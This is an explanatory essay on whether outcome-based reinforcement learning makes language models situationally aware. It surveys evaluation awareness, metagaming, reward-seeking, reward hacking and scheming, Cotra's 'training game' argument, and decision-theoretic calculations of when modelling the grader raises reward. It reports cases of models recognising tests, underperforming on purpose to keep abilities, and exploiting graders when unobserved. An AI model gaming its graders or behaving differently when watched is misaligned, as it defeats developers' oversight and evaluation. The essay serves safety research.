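# Whether outcome-based training makes AI models situationally aware

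## Outcome-based training and the kinds of awareness at issue

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards a language model based on the scored result of its attempt at a task, regardless of the steps it took. AI companies use it to turn general text predictors into systems that solve mathematics problems, write software and work through long tasks with tools. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and test it, and what its circumstances are, along with its ability to act on that knowledge. AI safety researchers want to know whether outcome-based training produces situational awareness, including when developers did not intend it.

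In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that future models may use information about themselves when choosing actions, because doing so would raise their reward on many training tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, suggested that heavy reinforcement learning on capable models might select for reasoning about how a task is scored. They suggested this might happen across many training set-ups and developers, because the reasoning helps to earn reward in most of them. The worry behind both texts is that a model that can tell a safety test from real use may behave well only in the test.

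People in this debate often conflate three claims. The capability claim is that models can recognise their situation. The use claim is that outcome-based training makes them use that knowledge in graded episodes, where an episode is one attempt from prompt to score. The carry-over claim is that they continue to use it outside training. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much confusion comes from citing a result about one in support of another.

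### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages in building a language model, developers adjust a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) points out that this text includes academic papers, code and social media posts that describe how companies train and test language models. A pretrained model may therefore have learned many facts about AI training before anyone has rewarded it for anything. Its objective at this stage is only to predict human documents, with no added incentive to make accurate statements about itself.

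Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. A grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward or score, gives each answer a number. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable and the tokens in low-scoring answers less so. The changed model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats for thousands of batches or more. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the shape of the update in one line, known as the policy gradient:

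$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\Delta\theta$ for the change the optimiser makes to them, and $\propto$ for "proportional to". The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token. The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer up to that point. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a single number that measures how good the result was. A positive value makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative value makes it less likely.

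Suppose a model makes four attempts at one programming problem. One attempt passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a common method, calculates $\Psi_t$ by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. The passing attempt gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four had passed, each would have got 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

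This method gives the same number to every token in an attempt. In the passing attempt, the optimiser applies the same weight to the decisive line of code, a redundant comment and a remark about what the hidden tests might check. Over many attempts, the effects on features that accompany success only by chance should roughly cancel out, since those features also appear in failures. But training keeps reinforcing a habit that goes with higher scores, whether or not a developer would have wanted it.

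Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* calls the algorithm it describes the most common choice for training open reasoning models. GRPO also typically assigns one number to each answer. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, adds a second network that estimates the expected reward at each token, so credit varies from token to token, but that credit still comes from the final reward.

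These methods predate 2024, but around then developers began to apply large amounts of reinforcement learning to reasoning models, which write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lambert dates the resulting jump in performance to the end of 2024. Manning's *Appendix A. References and further reading*, the reading list of a textbook on such models, describes OpenAI's o1 as generally regarded as the first reasoning model and DeepSeek-R1 as the first open one with a comprehensive technical report. The method seems to have needed a strong starting model. Lambert's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, an earlier edition of a chapter in his book, notes several indications that it became viable only on leading models from about 2024.

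The question is pressing for reasoning models because training affects their chain of thought as well as their answers. If a model writes three sentences about who will check its answer and the answer then scores well, the update makes those sentences more likely along with the solution. These models already know a great deal about AI training from their pretraining text, and they then go through a very large number of graded episodes. Researchers can also read some of what develops in the reasoning text, which they could hardly do with models that answered immediately.

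### What a grader is in practice

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known with ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores, passed through a logistic function, gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The reward model then scores new answers without people having to read them.

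When a task has a checkable answer, a program can grade the response. A textbook chapter from Manning gives answer matching and unit tests as examples. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the output. Developers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When no program can check the work, they can prompt another language model to judge it. Lambert reprints a prompt for such judges from an early and influential benchmark. It instructs the judge to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that these features sway judges that aren't told to ignore them.

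All of these graders score a finished answer, so training on human preferences is outcome-based, just as training on unit tests is. A process reward model instead marks each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a developer who trains on those marks is rewarding the steps. The term "outcome reward model" has a narrower meaning in this literature, where it usually refers to a network that estimates, token by token, whether the final answer will be right.

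No grader captures its designers' preferences perfectly. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match those preferences. In their plainest example, researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grasp a ball with a mechanical claw, and the people giving the feedback watched through a camera. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a grasp, and was rewarded for it. It could have learned this without any notion of a camera or a supervisor. The later evidence has to settle whether language models under similar pressure do acquire such notions.

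### Situational awareness and its three objects

Published definitions of situational awareness differ mostly in how much they require. Ngo and colleagues define it as the skill of working out which general knowledge applies to the model itself and to the setting it is running in, and using that knowledge to choose actions. They say this skill ranges from basic to advanced. They also warn against reading philosophical meaning into the word "awareness", since behavioural tests can measure what they mean by it.

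Berglund and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it. It must also be able to recognise which of those stages it is currently in, at least where the stages are distinguishable. Finally, this knowledge must be self-locating, a term from philosophy that they explain with an example. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt has to take a daily medicine, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the article. Likewise, a language model may have learned precisely how companies run safety tests but make no use of that knowledge, because it has not connected facts about "models like this" to the text it is producing now.

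That link is the most useful part of the definition. The rest is too strict for this question, since Berglund and colleagues illustrate the technical detail they mean with a human machine-learning engineer's understanding. A model with only a vague understanding of its own training could still guess that hidden tests will run on its code, write the code accordingly and earn the reward. Treating awareness as a matter of degree fits such cases better.

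Situational awareness can also be divided by what the model is aware of. One kind is awareness of the task set-up: which tools work, how much time or text the model may use, which files are present, and which tests it can run. Developers want models to know these things, and an agent that doesn't know them will do the job badly.

Another kind of situational awareness is knowledge of the evaluator, meaning who or what will score the output, what the scoring checks for and what it would miss. Some of this knowledge is harmless, since a model that answers people's questions needs some idea of what they find useful, but some of it concerns where the grader is weak.

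The last object of awareness is the deployment context: whether the input comes from training, a test or a real user, whether anything is monitoring the session, and what the output will cause. A model that mistakes a real company's server for a training exercise may act recklessly, while one that mistakes an exercise for real use may give its testers a more accurate picture of its behavior than they could have got deliberately.

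The objects of awareness overlap. For example, a file of tests in the working directory is part of the task set-up, and a good programmer runs it, but the fact that the same file will determine the score is about the evaluator. A model may also be well informed about one object and wrong about another, so a single overall score for situational awareness can mislead.

### What a model can do and what it does unprompted

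A capability is what a model can do when asked, while a propensity is what it does without being asked. Someone who can recognise a hidden camera when told to look for one may go a year without checking a room, so a test of capability provides very little evidence about propensity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed twelve language models 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked a closed question, either directly, about whether the record came from an evaluation, or indirectly, for instance about whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They averaged a model's answers to several such questions to give each record a score between 0 and 1, then computed how often a randomly chosen evaluation record scores above a randomly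 chosen record of real use. A model that guessed would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. The twelve models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

These figures show that the models can tell tests from real use well above chance. However, a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by as much as 0.08, so a low score can reflect badly chosen questions. Which model had written the record of real use also accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when in clean data it should account for none. Every model judged text by Anthropic's Claude to be more like real use than text by its competitors. Part of the models' apparent ability to detect tests is therefore a reaction to the writing model's style.

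Li and colleagues leave out propensity because methods for measuring it are less mature. Capability and propensity can change separately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in a footnote that over one stretch of o3's training, the model brought up alignment tests unprompted more and more often, but its ability to tell tests from real use when asked afterwards did not significantly improve. Studies like *EvalDetectBench* therefore support the capability claim, while the claim that models use this ability needs evidence about what they do when nobody has raised the subject.

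A model may also have unprompted awareness without putting it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between what a model represents internally, what it verbalises, and what influences its output. In all six openly available models studied, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale at the best layer. But a distinction that researchers can detect in the activations may not affect what the model writes.

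### Six notions that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use half a dozen terms that overlap in ordinary speech and often in the same transcript.

| Term | Meaning | What sort of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Recognising that the present input is a test and not real use | Knowledge of the deployment context |
| Grader awareness | Representing, in words or only in internal activations, that something will grade the present output | Knowledge of the evaluator |
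| Metagaming | Reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task itself does not mention | A pattern of reasoning |
| Reward-seeking | Behaviour that changes when the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards change | A disposition |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend | A way of scoring |
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developers' aims, and adapting behaviour under training or testing to protect it | A goal with a strategy |

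Evaluation awareness and grader awareness usually occur together, but a model can have one without the other. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview covers both under one heading, with a separate subsection for grader awareness that the model did not put into words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe an alignment test, a scenario designed to show whether a model acts as its developers intend, in which the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly identify its deployment context as such a test but misjudge the evaluator, concluding that the test rewards following instructions to the letter. Recognising the test can then lead the model to follow the dangerous instructions.

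A model can metagame without having a view on whether it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took the word from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. A model helping a real customer is metagaming if it obeys a rule because a monitor might catch a violation, even if it has not mistaken the customer for a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found reasoning in which a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage. Nobody could tell which one the model thought it was in, so a definition that depended on the answer would have been of little use there.

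A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that thinks about what its overseers reward, then ignores it in favour of some other value or even acts against it. Such a model is metagaming without seeking reward. The opposite case also occurs. In one of the paper's tests, a user asks for an odd number, while metadata attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at one point in its training) from the o3 run reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. It was seeking reward but arguably not metagaming, since the prompt contained the information about the grader. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the distinction but isn't evidence of how often such cases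 occur.

A model can reward hack without thinking about reward. The blog post that accompanies the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip. If the grader counts only failures, skipping tests improves the model's score, and training may make it a fixed habit triggered whenever a test looks hard. In an older, cruder case from reinforcement learning, a boat in a racing game circled and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. In principle, changing a model's beliefs can distinguish habit from reward-seeking. If the test-skipping model were convinced that graders now penalise skipped tests, it should stop skipping them if it is seeking reward and continue if skipping is only a habit. Højmark and colleagues based their measurement method on this idea.

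The reverse combination is harder to detect from outside. A reward-seeking model whose grader rewards exactly what the developers want will produce the same honest, competent work as a model that shares the developers' aims. The difference shows only when the grader and the developers disagree. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and as specific to a particular kind of input. In ordinary conversation, a model may rely on a rough sense of what users like, and it may reason about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training.

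Højmark and colleagues also use the term more broadly than earlier writers did, which affects comparisons between papers. In most previous work, the reward was the training signal. They also count approval from a test's grader or from a monitor in real use as reward, so their term covers what others call training-gaming and evaluation-gaming. It also covers the kind of hacking that Ngo and colleagues called situationally aware, where a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits a flaw only when it predicts that nobody will notice.

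A scheming model seeks a high score as a means to some further goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which seek it to protect something else, such as their chance of avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The instrumental kind is close to what most people mean by a schemer. The two may act identically while a grader is present, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Once the grader no longer has influence over the model, an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep seeking its approval. A terminal one can no longer get the approval it was seeking, and it is unclear what it would do next.

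One scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss is hard to classify even with this distinction. The model learns that if it does well on a set of questions, its developers will remove some of its abilities and will not deploy it. If it answers badly on purpose, it gives up points to keep its abilities, which looks like scheming and a poor way to seek reward. But the model might have guessed that the "real" hidden grader rewards whatever keeps it in service, in which case the wrong answers are reward-seeking. Evaluators cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, and the chain of thought does not always help.

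The outward pattern of scheming also does not prove that there is a schemer. Ngo and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The organisms evolved to detect when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resume it afterwards. Selection on the test results was enough to produce this pattern, without any training text about evaluations or a chain of thought in which to plan.

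## The argument and its premises

Unlike the digital organisms in that experiment, a language model may well have a concept of a test. The argument about outcome-based training concerns how repeated scoring affects a system that starts with that advantage.

### Alex and the training game

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) gives an early and detailed statement of the argument. Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company, Magma, that wants one model, Alex, to do scientific research through an ordinary computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a keyboard. It then applies reinforcement learning across a wide range of tasks. Alex earns reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, for fast code in which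 reviewers find no bugs, and for answers its raters believe are true. Cotra calls this human feedback on diverse tasks, but the raters may defer to an automatic score, and most of the training is outcome-based in the sense used here.

The story is deliberately simple, and Cotra thought it very unlikely to happen exactly this way. It also assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious safety measures.

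Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum. GPT-3 is near the bottom. It could generate text stating that OpenAI had trained it, but couldn't consistently predict text describing its own architecture. A dog that steals food only when nobody is looking is further along. She expected Alex to become more aware than schoolchildren, and roughly as aware as a student of English who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

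Alex would not need great insight for this, because its training would be full of evidence. Its ratings would show what raters look for and what they miss. Raters who want a useful assistant will teach Alex that it is a machine learning model. Magma also wants Alex to do machine learning research, which includes writing reward signals for models much like itself. Cotra thought that censoring all this evidence would destroy much of Alex's economic value.

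She then argued that Alex would use what it knew to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the overseers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that earns more reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. A more ordinary example is a model that improves a supply chain's visible daily efficiency but neglects protection against rare shortages, which its raters can't see.

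Cotra's argument compares the scores of two finished policies, one honest and one that games training. Where raters judge correctly, both earn the same reward. Where raters misjudge and Alex can tell, the gaming policy earns more. The honest policy can therefore tie at best, and only if training contains no such cases. But training does not necessarily find the higher-scoring policy. Cotra knew of arguments that training might favour honest strategies because they are simpler or more natural. She replied that it would be brittle to count on deep learning being strong enough to produce Alex yet too weak to find the extra reward. Her reply is more a reason for caution than evidence about what an optimiser will do.

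Cotra (2023), in the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, proposed a mechanism, "a kind of loss gradient toward building this kind of situational awareness", where loss is the quantity that training reduces. If each small gain in a model's understanding of its training slightly improves its predictions or its score, training will keep increasing that understanding. She compared this to arithmetic, where small models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 and larger ones seemed to have learned something closer to a procedure. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin, she was more cautious, guessing that a deeper understanding would help models get reward "in certain cases" and that training would then reinforce it. How strongly training favours situational awareness would then depend largely on how common those cases are.

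### Awareness as the default

Ngo and colleagues give three examples of self-knowledge that should raise a model's reward. Awareness of what it knows can help it state its confidence accurately, awareness of the common failings of AI systems can help it follow requests better, and awareness of its own abilities can help it choose a course of action likely to succeed. They then describe how a model might use the same awareness for reward hacking, by echoing a supervisor's stated views whether or not they are true, or by telling only lies that existing tools for inspecting its internals couldn't expose.

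In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training might produce schemers, Carlsmith (2023) distinguished a model's general knowledge of the world from its self-locating knowledge. He thought it very plausible that advanced models would absorb a great deal of general knowledge. He was less sure about self-locating knowledge, since predicting the next token may not require much of a self-concept, and a model can memorise "I'm GPT-4" as the right reply to a certain question. He still expected certain kinds of advanced system to have fairly full situational awareness by default. His extreme example was a robot butler, which has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what it is capable of. A software assistant that answers email and books meetings needs much of the same knowledge.

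Developers might prevent this by leaving information out of the training data, though Carlsmith notes that a more sophisticated model can infer more of what they leave out. When someone at Cotra's talk suggested hiding from a model whether it was in training, she answered that this was worth trying but not trivial. To make a widely deployed system believe that it was two years earlier and that it was still in training, a developer would have to remove every sign of the changes the system had made to the world. Developers also have a commercial reason to tell models more.

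Carlsmith's other suggestion was to rely on tasks that don't require situational awareness, such as coding. Coding has since become a standard subject for reinforcement learning with automatic graders. A model still doesn't need to know who will check a program to write a good one, but it may score higher by guessing what the hidden tests contain.

Most of these examples concern the task set-up or the model's own abilities. The butler, for instance, can know where it is standing without knowing who assigns its reward. The argument that useful systems will know their circumstances is therefore much stronger than the argument that training will make them think about their graders, and someone can accept the first without accepting the second.

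More recent statements of the argument draw on observation. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, said that anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning should expect evaluation awareness by default. He cited two findings. Anthropic had reported that awareness rose during the training of Claude Opus 4.5 and ended at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. Awareness also rose in a small training run against scheming, even though Apollo and OpenAI had removed the examples that showed it from the data.

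Both observations are evidence against the idea that the awareness came from a single company's mistake, but they are weaker evidence that outcome-based training in particular causes it. Hobbhahn said that the awareness in Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, while in an o3 checkpoint it looked more like a product of reinforcement learning for capabilities. He acknowledged that these might be different forms of awareness. The anti-scheming training run also began with a model that already showed some awareness.

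Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming "a broad category of convergently useful reasoning". They studied one stretch of o3's training in depth and report that metagaming also increased in later runs at OpenAI. These results support convergence across one company's runs, but it is still a conjecture that the same happens at other developers.

### Five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out premise by premise. Put together, their texts yield five, each of which could fail separately.

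1. Knowledge: models enter reinforcement learning already knowing a good deal about how developers train and grade models.
2. Payoff: on many training tasks, a model that works out what the grader checks scores higher than one that only does the task.
3. Selection: training strengthens that reasoning, and not just narrow habits that would earn the same points without it.
4. Generality: the strengthened reasoning extends to tasks and graders the model has never met.
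5. Resilience: ordinary countermeasures change the form of the reasoning without removing it.

Knowledge is the easiest to check. *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, an excerpt from Carlsmith's report, treats situational awareness as "a capability like any other", which shows in a model's answers, predictions and actions unless the model hides it. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of difficult questions on topics such as its architecture and training, with no worked examples in the prompt. But OpenAI had already trained that version on human feedback, so the result doesn't establish what the model knew before that training. A proper test would use a model that has only been pretrained.

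The argument requires that knowledge about the evaluator, in particular, helps a model score higher in training. Evidence that models do better when they know the date or their own limits is not evidence for this premise or against it. The premise would be false if doing the work well were the surest way to a high score on nearly all training tasks. Whether it is depends on how often the grader rewards something other than doing the task well, and on how much reasoning it takes for a model to consider the difference.

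Selection can fail even where Payoff holds. A fixed habit of skipping difficult tests earns the same points as working out each time what the grader ignores, and it takes less computation. Carlsmith roughly estimated the extra computation for the case of scheming. He supposed a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and spends at least ten of them deciding to play along with its training, which is about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. He called this a toy calculation of unclear applicability, and it transfers poorly to reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Still, it is plausible that training would favor a fixed habit, which uses almost no computation, unless thinking about the grader earned enough extra reward to make up for the computation it uses.

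Cotra's comparison with arithmetic was meant to make it believable that the skill generalizes. A model that has learned to carry tens can add numbers it has never seen. By analogy, a model trained to try to predict what a grader will reward could do so for any grader. But it might instead learn to do this only for hidden tests in programming tasks. To find out which happens, researchers need to test models with graders unlike those used in training.

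In support of Resilience, Cotra considered the measures she expected a company like Magma to take, including more thoughtful raters, more varied tasks and staged situations in which Alex might misbehave. She thought these would prevent most everyday misconduct but would not stop Alex from playing the training game. Alex would look for what the better raters still overlook, and when it had a chance to misbehave, it would estimate how likely the situation was to be staged. Ngo and colleagues similarly conclude that penalising misbehaviour rewards subtler misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that during alignment training, a model may more easily adjust its guess about what the environment rewards than acquire the motives its developers intended.

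Wiblin and Cotra illustrated the difficulty with an example. On Wednesday a model copies the unit tests into its code and gets a reward. On Thursday someone notices and penalises it. On Friday it writes the program properly. The model may have lost the inclination to cheat or become more careful about getting caught, and Friday's code would look the same either way. Cotra reported that people's intuitions differ. Some think that rewarding deception even once in 10,000 attempts gives the deceiver an edge. Others compare training to bringing up a child who occasionally gets away with sneaking sweets but is usually caught, and who grows up with a lasting sense that going behind people's backs doesn't work. She called the question very unclear and wanted better experiments on it.

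Good behaviour after a countermeasure is therefore poor evidence for or against Resilience. In an invented example from Cotra's talk, a model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of examples to pass a safety test, while one with 10 trillion needs about three. Larger models might be more inclined to be safe, or just quicker to see what the testers want. If good behaviour were the only measure, Resilience would be compatible with any result. Researchers can test it by checking whether, after the countermeasure, the model's behaviour still shifts when they change what it believes about its grader.

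### What each claim needs

| Premise | Capability claim | Use claim | Carry-over claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Almost enough by itself | Needed | Needed |
| Payoff | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Selection | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Generality | Not needed | Not needed | Needed beyond tasks that resemble training |
| Resilience | Not needed | Needed if developers apply countermeasures during training | Needed |

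The capability claim could be true even if outcome-based training had no effect, because a model that has read about AI training and can connect what it read to itself already satisfies the claim. The use claim depends on Selection because a model acting from blind habit doesn't use any knowledge of its situation. The use claim would still be true if the model had one way of thinking about graders for code and another for essays.

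The carry-over claim is the most demanding, because the reasoning has to persist both on new tasks and after the alignment training that developers usually do before releasing a model. A limited version is easier to meet, since a customer's programming job may look so much like a training task that even a narrow habit of wondering about hidden tests would show up in it. The result is convergent only if Payoff and Selection also hold for most developers' tasks and graders.

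None of the three claims amounts to scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 know a great deal about AI training, can reason at length and sometimes reward hack, yet their chains of thought in ordinary training environments show no traces of scheming. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on its chains of thought to look harmless. If chains of thought are a fair guide to a model's reasoning, a model can know about its training and sometimes reward hack without scheming. This doesn't count against the use claim, because a model can think about its grader without having any further goal.

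### An early doubt

One participant in an online discussion of Cotra's essay didn't expect a system with no situational awareness before fine-tuning to gain any through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reply was that awareness would become more likely as people pushed AI systems towards more ambitious tasks, and that if current methods couldn't produce it, developers would probably move on to methods that could. That may be right, but it is a prediction about developers and gives no reason to think that rewarding outcomes produces awareness.

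The policy gradient gives the doubt some support, because an update can only make more likely what the model has already written in some attempt. If a model never produces a thought about its grader, training cannot reinforce such thoughts. But the doubt applies only to a system that starts without awareness. If pretraining has already supplied the knowledge, and a few attempts in a thousand mention the grader, training can amplify those mentions. The doubt is therefore a reason to reject outcome-based training as the original source of awareness, but it does not undermine the use claim, provided that Knowledge holds.

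## When modelling the evaluator raises the score

Training can amplify a model's thoughts about its grader only if attempts with such thoughts tend to score higher than attempts without them. The Payoff premise is that they do on many tasks. Decision theory lets us calculate how much a model could gain from these thoughts on a given task. The possible gain ranges from nothing to a sizeable share of the reward.

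### The value of knowing the rule

Suppose a model must choose an answer $a$ without knowing which scoring rule $g$ will apply to it, and let $R(a,g)$ be the reward that rule $g$ gives to answer $a$. The value of knowing the rule is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_g\big[\max_a R(a,g)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_g\big[R(a,g)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over all the rules that might apply, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the model learns which rule applies before it answers, so it picks the best answer for that rule. In the second, it has to answer without that information, so it picks the answer with the highest average reward. $V$ is the difference between the two terms, in units of reward. It is a special case of the value of information, a concept that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) traces to Howard (1966).

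$V$ is never negative, because a model that knows the rule can still give the answer it would have given without knowing it. That answer scores the same as before, and under some rules another answer may score higher. In 1967 Good proved more generally that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the agent's choices must not change the probabilities of the things it is uncertain about. A grader that developers fix in advance meets this condition. But if developers applied a stricter rule to every attempt whose reasoning mentioned the tests, a model could lose reward by thinking about the rule, even if the thinking itself used no resources.

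When one answer is best under every rule, $V$ is zero. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24 and an exact checker marks the result, the model should answer 408 whichever checking program the developers chose. $V$ can still be slightly above zero when the format of the answer matters. If a checker accepts "0.5" and rejects "1/2", knowing this helps the model, unless the prompt already specifies the format.

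$V$ is also zero when the same rule always applies, however bad that rule is, because both terms then equal the best score available under it. A model trained against one flawed grader can learn by trial and error, over many batches, to produce whatever that grader overrates, without having to work out the rule within an episode. Exploiting a flaw can therefore raise the score a lot even when knowing the rule adds nothing, so examples of reward hacking don't by themselves show that modelling the grader raises the score.

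Information can also be worthless to a model that already has it in another form. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much to eat based on a user's step count. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the same step count adds nothing. Likewise, a model that has read a test file gains nothing from a summary of it.

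### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has to write a program, and the prompt doesn't mention grading. Hidden tests score the program with probability 0.6, and a language model that judges style scores it with probability 0.4. The model can write terse code or code with long explanations, which sometimes push the program past the length limit, so it loses points on the tests.

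| | Terse code | Explained code |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests (probability 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Style judge (probability 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the model doesn't know which grader it will face, terse code earns 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average and explained code earns 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78, so it should always explain its code. If it does know, it can write terse code for the tests and explained code for the judge, and earn 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is 0.18 more than the best it can do without knowing.

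*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses a table of this kind to explain why perfect information never hurts. After multiplying each row by its probability, one can add up each column and take the larger total, or add up the largest entries from each row. The second result is never smaller than the first. Here it is 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96, compared with 0.78.

A real model would more often have a hint, such as a testing library in the project folder, than full knowledge. Suppose the hint points to the right grader 80% of the time, whichever grader it is. When the tests do the scoring, a model that follows the hint earns 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. When the judge does, it earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The average is 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.868, so the hint raises the average score by 0.088, about half as much as full knowledge does.

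Following a hint that is right with probability $q$ gives an average reward of $0.5 + 0.46q$, which exceeds 0.78 only if $q$ is above about 0.61. The best policy ignores a less reliable hint. A model that followed a hint with 55% reliability would average 0.753 instead of 0.78. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a similar theorem about agents that are unsure of the probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value. Free information can have negative value for such an agent if it must act on the information, but not if it can ignore it. A model that guesses badly about its graders may therefore score worse than one that never thinks about them, and training would then discourage the guessing.

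The value of knowing the grader also depends on how uncertain the model is about which one applies. If the tests graded 95% of the work, terse code would nearly always be the right choice, and knowing the grader would add only 0.035. The value peaks at 0.21 when the tests grade 70% of the work, where the two styles score the same on average. Modelling the grader is therefore most valuable when developers use several graders that disagree about the same answers and the prompts leave real doubt about which one applies.

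### What the extra reasoning costs

A model has to use tokens to work out who will grade it. This lowers its reward if developers subtract points for length, or if a length limit means that thinking about the grader leaves too few tokens for the task. If the reduction is $c$, then following the 80% hint raises the model's overall reward only when $c$ is below 0.088.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model is penalized 0.01 for every 100 tokens. The penalty would cancel the gain if the model used 880 tokens to reason about the grader. If it needed 500, the penalty would be 0.05 and the net gain 0.038. The hint would then have to be right about 72% of the time, rather than 61%, to be worth pursuing.

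The score lost by thinking about graders, $c$, matters more if the model does it on every task, including those where it makes no difference. Suppose it lowers the score by 0.02 each time and raises it by 0.088 only on tasks like the one above. Those tasks would have to make up more than about 23% of the training set for the habit to raise the average score. A model that thought about graders only in doubtful cases would score higher. If developers neither penalise length nor set a tight limit, $c$ is close to zero and even rare gains are enough. Training would then also do little to discourage a model from speculating about graders where it gains nothing.

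### Which knowledge earns reward

Knowing the task set-up nearly always affects reward, because an agent that doesn't know it will do badly under almost any grader. The same calculation applies, with the unknown feature of the set-up replacing the unknown rule.

Knowledge of the evaluator matters only when following the instructions doesn't guarantee the highest score. If the instructions specify everything the grader looks at, and the grader rewards following them, following them is the best policy under every rule and $V$ is zero. If the instructions leave something open, as in the coding example, where nobody told the model whether to explain its work, a good guess about the grader raises the score without going against what anyone asked for. The more worrying case is a grader that rewards something the instructions don't ask for, or even forbid, because the model then gains by departing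 from them. $V$ is positive in both of these cases, so we can't tell from a positive value whether the knowledge does harm.

If developers compute reward only in training, a model gets no direct reward for knowing whether it is in training or deployment. Every episode that contributes to an update is a training episode, so knowing this cannot change which answer scores best. Behaving differently in deployment would neither raise nor lower the model's reward.

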